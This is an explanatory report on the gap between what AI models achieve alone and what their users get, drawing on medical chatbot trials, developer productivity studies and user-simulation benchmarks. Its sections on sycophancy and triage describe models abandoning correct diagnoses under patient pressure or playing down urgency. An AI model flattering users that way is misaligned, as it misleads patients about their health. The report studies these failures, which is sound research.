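# Why People Get Poor Results from Capable AI Tools

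## What the gap is and how it is measured

Large language models are AI systems that respond to requests in ordinary language by writing text or computer code, or by operating software. The strongest can now solve problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Two organizations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic says took 11 days of largely autonomous work.

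People who use capable AI models often get much worse results than the models produce alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used language models on biology problems beat novices who didn't, but on many of the tests they scored below the same models working alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a similar shortfall among people who asked chatbots about symptoms. A user could in principle give the model the whole problem and copy out the reply, so the shortfall is surprising. It also isn't inevitable. Alpöge guided the search for his proof himself, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

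### Person alone, model alone, assisted user

To measure the gap, a study needs three scores on the same tasks. The first is for people working without AI. The second is for the model alone, given the full task directly. The third is for assisted users, who do the task with the model's help and whose final answers the researchers mark.

Suppose people get 60 percent of a set of tax questions right by themselves, the model alone gets 90 percent, and people who consult the model get 75 percent. Consulting the model raises people's scores by 15 points but leaves them 15 points below the model. A study needs the unassisted group's score to measure the gain and the model's own score to measure the shortfall.

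*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines the two comparisons. Augmentation means that the assisted user does better than the person alone, and synergy means that the assisted user does better than both the person alone and the model alone. If P, M and A are the scores of the person, the model and the assisted user, there is augmentation when A − P is positive and synergy when A − max(P, M) is positive. The table sets the invented example beside two real ones that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

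| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Assisted user | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions (invented) | 60% | 90% | 75% | +15 | −15 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The two real experiments had the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI system of the same accuracy, but one ended in a loss and the other in synergy. The AI's accuracy therefore can't by itself determine what people get from it. Participants saw the AI's prediction without having to choose a task or word a request, so they lost the four points on hotel reviews while deciding whether to believe the prediction. A chatbot user can also lose points earlier, such as when choosing a task or wording a request.

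Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Augmentation is the useful measure when law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the final decision. If the model could do the job unsupervised, a negative number in the last column is a reason to let it. Researchers mostly measure augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone.

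The model-alone score also reflects the researchers' preparation, because they give the model a written task that includes the relevant facts. A real user often starts with a vague problem and has to work out which facts are relevant. The 90 percent in the invented example is therefore the score of a model given a well-prepared question, and some of the 15-point shortfall arises because users had to do that preparation themselves. For some tasks, the comparison hardly makes sense. For example, a model alone can't write the speech a user has in mind if nobody tells it who the speech is for.

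A looser term for the gap is capability overhang, the difference between what existing models can do and what people get from them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) applies the term to the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI. As evidence, it reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. That figure doesn't show how much better the power users' work is, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in heavier use. The overhang is broader than an assisted user's shortfall on a given task, because it includes people who never try the tool or use it only for trivial questions.

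In *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, on the blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick attributes a large part of the overhang to how people interact with AI. He says the vast majority use chatbots, usually free versions that run weaker models. The interface and the weaker model are separate causes, so a fair measurement has to give the assisted user the same model that it tests alone. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that a briefing assembled by AI was impressive but needed triple-checking, and that preparing it by hand took seconds. Some of the overhang may be capability that particular people have no good reason to use.

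### What a text box changes

The idea that an interface can make a capable machine hard to use is much older than chatbots. *Cognitive Engineering*, by the psychologist Donald Norman (1986), starts from the observation that what people want to control differs from what a machine lets them adjust. A bather cares about the temperature and flow of the water, but a bath with two taps only lets them adjust the hot and cold water separately. The gulf of execution is Norman's term for the difficulty of getting from a goal to the right actions. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling from what the machine displays whether the goal has been reached. Norman's refrigerator had both problems, because its two dials affected each other in ways the labels did not explain, and he had to wait 24 hours to see the effect of a change.

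Norman divided the crossing of this gap into seven stages, but warned that people skip and repeat stages in practice. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies the actions and executes them, then perceives the result, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Buttons and menus help at several of these stages. They remind the user what is possible and turn a choice directly into an action, and the screen can show what the action did.

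*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) contrasts two kinds of interface. In the first, the user and the program hold a conversation, in which the user describes what should happen and the program describes what did. In the second, the user acts directly on visible objects, as in a spreadsheet, where changing a number immediately changes the totals. Conversation offers the abstraction of language, but it puts an intermediary between the user and the thing the user cares about. Designers spent much of the following decades moving from the first kind to the second. Chatbots returned to conversation, but they are far better at it than earlier programs were.

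A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. The context is everything the model can draw on when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far and any files the user has attached.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that free text narrows the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to translate an intention into commands. Norman described a writer who wanted a letter to look better and had to work out that this meant replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file. Today the writer can type "make this letter look better". The user still has to form the intention, which earlier research on interfaces had mostly taken for granted. The model accepts any sentence, so nothing on the screen indicates which sentence would have worked well. "Write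 a toast for Taylor" is an acceptable prompt, but it leaves out that Taylor is a close friend, that the occasion is a retirement party and that the toast should last five minutes.

Subramonyam and colleagues call this new difficulty the gulf of envisioning. Users don't know whether the model can do the task, how best to instruct it, or what kind of output to expect. They add that the gulf of evaluation may widen, since the output varies and users have to check its facts, relevance and quality themselves. Users can see whether a button has made text bold, but a layperson can't see from a fluent page of legal advice whether it is correct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes prompting as the standard way to use these models and the gulf of envisioning as a central problem for designers.

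The usual interface to a very capable model is a text box, which is primitive in two respects. The model has little context beyond what the user thinks to supply, whereas a colleague would know the project, the client and last week's decision. The screen also shows little about what the system can do or how certain its answers are.

An agent is a model that carries out many steps itself, using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. An agent that can read the user's own documents starts with much more context than a chatbot does, but the user still has to say what they want and now has a longer piece of work to check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that as programming agents get better at solving tasks, the main obstacle to their usefulness becomes how people communicate with them, steer them and verify their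 work. They criticize the standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) for rewarding the agent for finishing alone. Such benchmarks provide only the model-alone score, not the other two.

### Trials, conversation logs and simulated users

Evidence about users comes mainly from randomized trials with people, logs of real conversations, and benchmarks in which a second model simulates the user.

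In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and mark their answers against known solutions. If they also run the model by itself on the same tasks, they can compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference between the two groups to the model's help. No other kind of evidence provides both. These trials are somewhat artificial, because participants work on problems that researchers chose for them.

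The main weakness of trials is that they test old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. About 62 percent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, and half did not specify the version. Much of the lag seems to come from researchers choosing old models rather than from slow research. Among studies of model families still under development, trials tested models about as recent as those in other studies, though this group included only 22 trials.

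*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) analysed 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, in medicine and other fields. By 2026, 97 percent of the publications whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor appeared after that successor's release. For about four in five of the journal articles in that group, the successor was already out when the manuscript reached the journal, so faster journals would not fix the lag.

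*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against discarding old studies wholesale, since the age of a model doesn't show how durable a mechanism is. It recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies about the present. For the gap between users and models, the model-alone score will probably go out of date first, because a new release can change it overnight. How people word requests and decide what to believe is likely to change more slowly. The meta-analyses offer some support for this, since they found augmentation without synergy in 2024 and again in 2026, in almost entirely different sets of studies. But an old trial can't establish the size of today's gap, because a stronger model raises the score that users fall short of and may also be easier to use.

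Conversation logs record how people use AI on their own problems, in quantities that no trial can match. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the release of their anonymized chats. AI models first tagged each turn for signals such as user frustration or an implicit refusal by the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each conversation for signs of failure, based on a short report of those tags.

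A log contains neither the user's actual goal nor the right answer, so the label has to be inferred. Potts and Sudhof checked their labels by comparing two AI labellers. The two agreed on whether and how visibly a conversation had failed in 94 percent of cases when they worked from the reports, and in 86 percent when they read the raw transcripts. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks because both labellers read the same report, so an error in its tags would mislead both. Logs can show where conversations go wrong, but they can't be used to measure the size of the gap because they don't include the person or the model working alone.

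Logs also become outdated. The WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, and when Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, failure rates fell considerably. They could do this only for single-turn conversations, because nobody knows how the original users would have responded to a different reply. Wang and colleagues note that open records of people working with programming agents are scarce to begin with.

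Benchmarks with simulated users avoid the delay. In τ-bench, a widely used example, one model plays an airline or shop customer with a written goal, an agent tries to help that customer, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct. Researchers can run it on a new model immediately and repeat it cheaply with the same simulated customers.

The simulated customers don't behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 of these tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They supplied complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people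 compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Scores from two benchmarks with simulated users are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same simulator. The direction of the error is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators inflate success rates overall, while *Lost in Simulation* found that they overstate success on moderately difficult tasks and understate it on hard ones. Where simulators do inflate success, the benchmark understates the gap, because it includes few of the vague, impatient or mistaken messages that lower success rates with real users.

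## When members of the public ask a chatbot about symptoms

Health questions are useful for studying the gap because doctors can agree on the right answers in advance and many people already ask chatbots about their health. Bean and colleagues ran their trial at the University of Oxford in autumn 2024 and published it in February 2026. Their transcripts show where in a conversation the right answers were lost.

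### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to, and their combined lists became the marking key. The illnesses ranged from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The scenarios also included irrelevant details that participants had to filter out.

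The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each participant did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

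Participants were asked to say which health service they needed and to name every medical condition they considered relevant to that decision. The second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

### Where the right answer disappeared

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario to the models directly. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average, while people using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The table also shows the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition to the user.

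| Model | Model alone, given the whole scenario | Mentioned by the model in conversation | Named by the assisted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points before the user had to choose anything, and by at least 31 more afterwards. So in roughly a third of conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

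The losses during the conversation came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users relied on closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Such a question leads the model to discuss stress when the user needs to know what else might be wrong.

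The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it expanded on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model advised calling a partial American phone number and also the Australian emergency line.

In one alarming example, two users described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words but got different advice. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. The other reported a sudden "worst headache ever", a stiff neck and an inability to stand light, and was sent to the emergency room, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but patients have no way of knowing which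 words those are.

The later losses came from choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 percent of those were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent of those were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The University of Oxford's summary of the trial (2026) lists three main problems, one of which is that users received a mix of good and bad information and struggled to tell them apart. Two users seem to have relied on the AI's manner, and one noted that it "seemed pretty confident".

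Part of this later drop is due to the scoring. Participants lost no marks for listing wrong conditions, so anyone who copied out everything GPT-4o suggested would have kept the full 65.7 percent. The scoring penalized participants for narrowing down the list, which is a reasonable thing to do. But the narrowing was nearly useless, since the conditions they kept were hardly more accurate than the full set.

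### Compared with searching the web

The control group did better. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 47 percent of the control group's answers named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

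The groups did not differ detectably in how well they decided what to do. Participants chose the right service in about 43 percent of all responses, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Chatbot users were worse at explaining the illness, but the trial gives no evidence that they chose worse care than people who searched the web.

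The models were much weaker on this question. Alone, they picked the right service 56.3 percent of the time on average. Llama 3 was right 48.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than the people using it, so perfect communication would have helped those users very little.

The usual ways of testing a medical model would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60 percent, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. On some topics, a model scored over 80 percent while its users scored under 20 percent.

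Simulated patients did not predict the human participants' results either. GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge in 300 conversations with the three models. It named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the human participants, and struggled with different scenarios. That was still about a third lower than the 94.9 percent the models reached on their own. Simulated patients don't get tired or impatient, so human carelessness can't be the whole explanation for the lost answers.

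### Objections to the trial

The 94.9 percent baseline may overstate how well the models would perform for people who fall ill at home, who don't have a case history written by doctors. This matters less for the comparison within the trial, because the participants had the same text as the models and could have passed on all of it.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,387 diagnostic cases without involving human users. The models first received each case as a structured record, then had to gather the facts themselves by questioning a simulated patient, who answered strictly from the record. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when the models had to ask questions. GPT-4o dropped from 67 to 32 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64 to 25 percent.

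The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they covered only 10 to 37 percent of the fields in the record, and the models often offered a diagnosis well before using all 20 turns. Interviewing a patient is evidently a different skill from diagnosing a written case, and some of what looks like a failure by users comes from the models not asking enough. Accuracy was also 7 to 8 points lower when the simulated patient spoke like someone with little education than when it gave the same facts but spoke like someone highly educated.

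Another objection is that the control group could search the web, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. It compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which is the more practical comparison for most people. The result may depend on the country, though, because British participants could go straight to the NHS website, and people elsewhere may have nothing as good.

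The participants were also pretending to be ill, for £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than a frightened patient, and they could not answer questions about symptoms that the text left out. But they had a clear written account of the illness and were not in pain while they typed, so it is hard to say which way the pretence biased the results. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants. They concentrated on common conditions, so the results might differ for rare ones.

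The most common objection is that the three models are now out of date. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming a condition, since the models alone were already correct about 95 percent of the time. A newer model would have to ask better questions or present its answer in a way that users could act on. Advice on which service to use left much more room for improvement, but progress was slow for a while. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases. The best version, o1-mini, was right 78 percent of the time, and newer versions were no better overall than older ones.

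Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Whether the trial's findings still apply therefore depends mainly on how current models behave in conversation.

### Do newer models ask?

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at that time (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). They wrote four cases that begin with a short, vague message and become more worrying later. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

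One case opens with a patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. In later messages, the patient mentions having diabetes, skipping an insulin dose and breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. None of the three models' first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medication. A patient who read the tips about bland food and closed the chat would not have mentioned the skipped insulin.

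Eight of the 12 replies also contained at least three questions that bore on urgency, and when patients said they planned to do something dangerous, such as going to sleep and waiting it out, the models corrected them 8 of 9 times. Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice. With it, no model opened with home-care advice, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. With four cases and one run of each, the test can show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

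Larger tests with simulated patients found the same omission. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history 93 percent of the time, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed to ask 66 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's interviews were otherwise orderly, and it almost never repeated a question.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes two conversations in which simulated patients sent GPT-6 Sol the same opening message and received the same first reply. One patient then volunteered an old eyesight measurement, which the model used. The other, who was private and short of time, asked to keep things focused, which ended the information gathering. The quality of the consultation depended on the patient knowing what was worth mentioning, and many of the Oxford participants did not know this.

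Models sometimes answer even when part of the message is visibly missing. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers cut off the second half of a user's last message. GPT-5.5 gave a detailed three-month plan in response to one such fragment, a request for help with mild postpartum depression.

### Settling on an answer too early

Premature closure is a medical term for committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for it using 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Some of the questions were vague but sounded harmless, and doctors had judged that a good answer needed more context. GPT-5.4 answered 73 percent of these prematurely, and DeepSeek R1 96 percent.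 When a vague question sounded urgent, the rates fell to between 5 and 36 percent.

Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern. When a patient wrote that their chest hurt, all three models immediately responded with emergency warnings and questions. Current models are fairly cautious when a message sounds alarming, so the greater risk is with serious illnesses that patients describe mildly.

Handler and colleagues used other AI models to judge the answers, and their figures don't show how much harm the early answers did. Many complaints that seem minor are minor, and someone asking casually about one may prefer a quick general answer to a series of follow-up questions. Telling the models to seek clarification when context was missing reduced premature closure by only 4 to 8 points across all the questions.

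An early mistake can also be hard to correct. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models worked through each case in three rounds, requesting test results one at a time. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its final diagnosis was also wrong or only partly right 66 percent of the time. Models that requested more of the available results were more accurate.

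These were specialist cases with no patient to talk to, so the percentages don't apply to a worried person at home. The differences between models are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

### Agreeing with the patient's own theory

Many people come to a chatbot with a theory of what is wrong, and the model may agree with them even when they are mistaken, a tendency called sycophancy. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in nine models. They gave each model a full description of the symptoms and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms, so any change in the model's answer was a response to pressure rather than evidence.

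On average, the models moved the patient's theory to the top of their list in 23 percent of conversations, and in 32 percent when the theory was a plausible alternative to the right diagnosis. For plausible theories, the rate was lower in the two most widely used models tested, at 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 3 percent of conversations, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B agreed in half.

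A chatbot can reject the patient's theory and still abandon its own diagnosis. When given a plausible but wrong theory, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42 percent of conversations, most often to a third condition that nobody had proposed. A user who merely keeps objecting may therefore get a new answer and mistake it for a better-informed one.

Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 960 responses from the tool to variations on 60 written cases. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. When a borderline case mentioned that family or friends were playing the symptoms down, the tool's recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The tool recognized classic emergencies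 such as stroke, but in 52 percent of the emergencies it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

According to the Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect normal use, because the tool is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. The objection is fair, since a conversation could bring out facts that a single response misses, but the patient still has to supply those facts. In the first replies that Hua and colleagues collected from general-purpose models, home-care advice came before the questions, which gives some patients a reason to stop before answering.

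### Trials with people who are really ill

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with models released in 2026. Two large studies by Google researchers come closest, but both used older models and people with health concerns of their own.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. To measure accuracy, the researchers checked whether the AI's top five diagnoses included one that the participant reported receiving from a health professional.

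All four versions that questioned the user were more accurate than the user-led one, by 28 percent on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between models that followed the standard questions doctors learn and models that chose their own. This is good evidence that missing information also reduces accuracy for people with real symptoms, and that a model can recover some of that information by asking questions.

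However, Breda and colleagues scored only the AI's list. They did not measure what patients concluded from it, which is the step where the Oxford participants lost half of their remaining right answers. The study also had no group without AI, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. Some of them had seen a health professional before the chat, which may have made their descriptions unusually helpful.

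Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tan, Thompson and colleagues studied people getting ready for a medical appointment (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). Some used a plain chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Others used a structured version, which was the same model with instructions to gather background, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor. Among people who answered the survey, 74 percent of those who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57 percent of those who used the plain chatbot. Doctors who did not know the study's design rated 67 percent of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 51 percent of the plain ones.

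Tan and colleagues did not test whether anyone identified an illness or chose the right care. They found no significant correlation between the patients' ratings and the doctors', so a patient feeling well prepared is a poor guide to whether a doctor would judge the preparation good.

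## Deciding which tasks to give the AI

In the health trials, researchers chose the task and, for most participants, the tool. Outside a trial, people first have to decide whether to use AI. They can go wrong by using it where it doesn't help or by not using it where it would. The first error is easier to study because researchers can compare how long people take with and without AI, but they have no AI use to measure when someone never thinks of trying it.

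### Short tasks

Using a chatbot takes time even for a small task, because the user has to write a request, wait, and read the reply. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies, with 2,691 participants in total, to test whether people allow for this time. Each of the 24 tasks took under five minutes and had an easy and a harder version, such as adding 27 and 56 for the easy one and adding seven numbers for the harder one. The chatbot, GPT-4o, was on the same page as the task.

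To compare expected and actual time savings, the researchers asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take. They randomly assigned 1,001 people, including 307 from the prediction group, to do the tasks either alone or with the chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured, all tasks | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
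| Measured, easy versions | 60.2 s | 70.2 s | −10.0 s |

Using AI saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. People predicted their unaided times fairly well, but tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people expected the whole task to take, even though 41 percent of the requests were pasted from the instructions.

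AI did make the work feel easier. Participants rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale with AI and 2.36 without it, a reduction about a third smaller than people had predicted. The researchers also discarded wrong or poor answers before comparing times, so the timings leave out a small gain in quality. They discarded 2.3 percent of answers with AI and 4.7 percent without it.

People also used AI more often than others said they would prefer to. One group was asked how they would prefer to do each task, and chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks. A separate group, who could consult the chatbot or ignore it, used it for 47 percent. For five of the tasks, including 27 + 56, an average of 2.3 percent of people said they would prefer AI, but between 21 and 54 percent used it. Yu and colleagues interpret this as people underestimating their own use. However, the comparison can't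 show how many individuals misjudged their own habits, because the two groups were different people, the question was about preference, and a single message sent out of curiosity counted as use.

Using AI once made people more likely to use it again. In the last study, 592 people either did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of these tasks, and those who had started alone used it on 27.7 percent. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. The second round came immediately after the first, so the effect may be inertia within one sitting and isn't evidence of a lasting habit.

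GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might reply faster or better, but people would still spend as long typing a request for something they could do themselves in a minute. The participants were also paid survey-takers with little at stake, and the results don't apply to longer tasks, where AI can save more work.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence on longer tasks is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on software projects in which they had an average of five years' experience. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

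The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to. If they had always known when it would help, permission to use it could hardly have slowed them down, so some of the slowdown must come from using it on the wrong tasks. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but they slowed down about as much as the rest. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take tracked the actual times reasonably well (a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They mainly misjudged what difference the AI would make.

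Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The projects were large and old, and the developers had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models.

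METR started a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero change.

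These estimates are hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several coding agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

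METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers held back the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. Still, developers would find it hard to misjudge a difference as large as 20 hours versus two. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the missing tasks and developers using values that deliberately favoured large gains, and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent.

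Users themselves report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

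### Guessing from a few answers

People who see a colleague solve a difficult calculus problem can safely assume that the colleague can add. They make similar assumptions about AI models, but those assumptions are less reliable.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. A program could predict the changes that did occur from the text of the questions, which means that people generalize in consistent ways.

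The paper also explains how a better model can produce worse results. Let *t(x)* be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h(x)* be the share of the user's questions that are *x*. The success rate in use is the sum of *h(x)* × *t(x)* over all questions. An ordinary benchmark fixes *h* in advance, but in real life people choose it according to what they think the model can do.

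Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A user notices this, gives it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught earlier. The user reasonably concludes that it is good at mathematics, gives it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. The success rate has dropped from 100 to 67 percent, although the second model is better. Whether the user is better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

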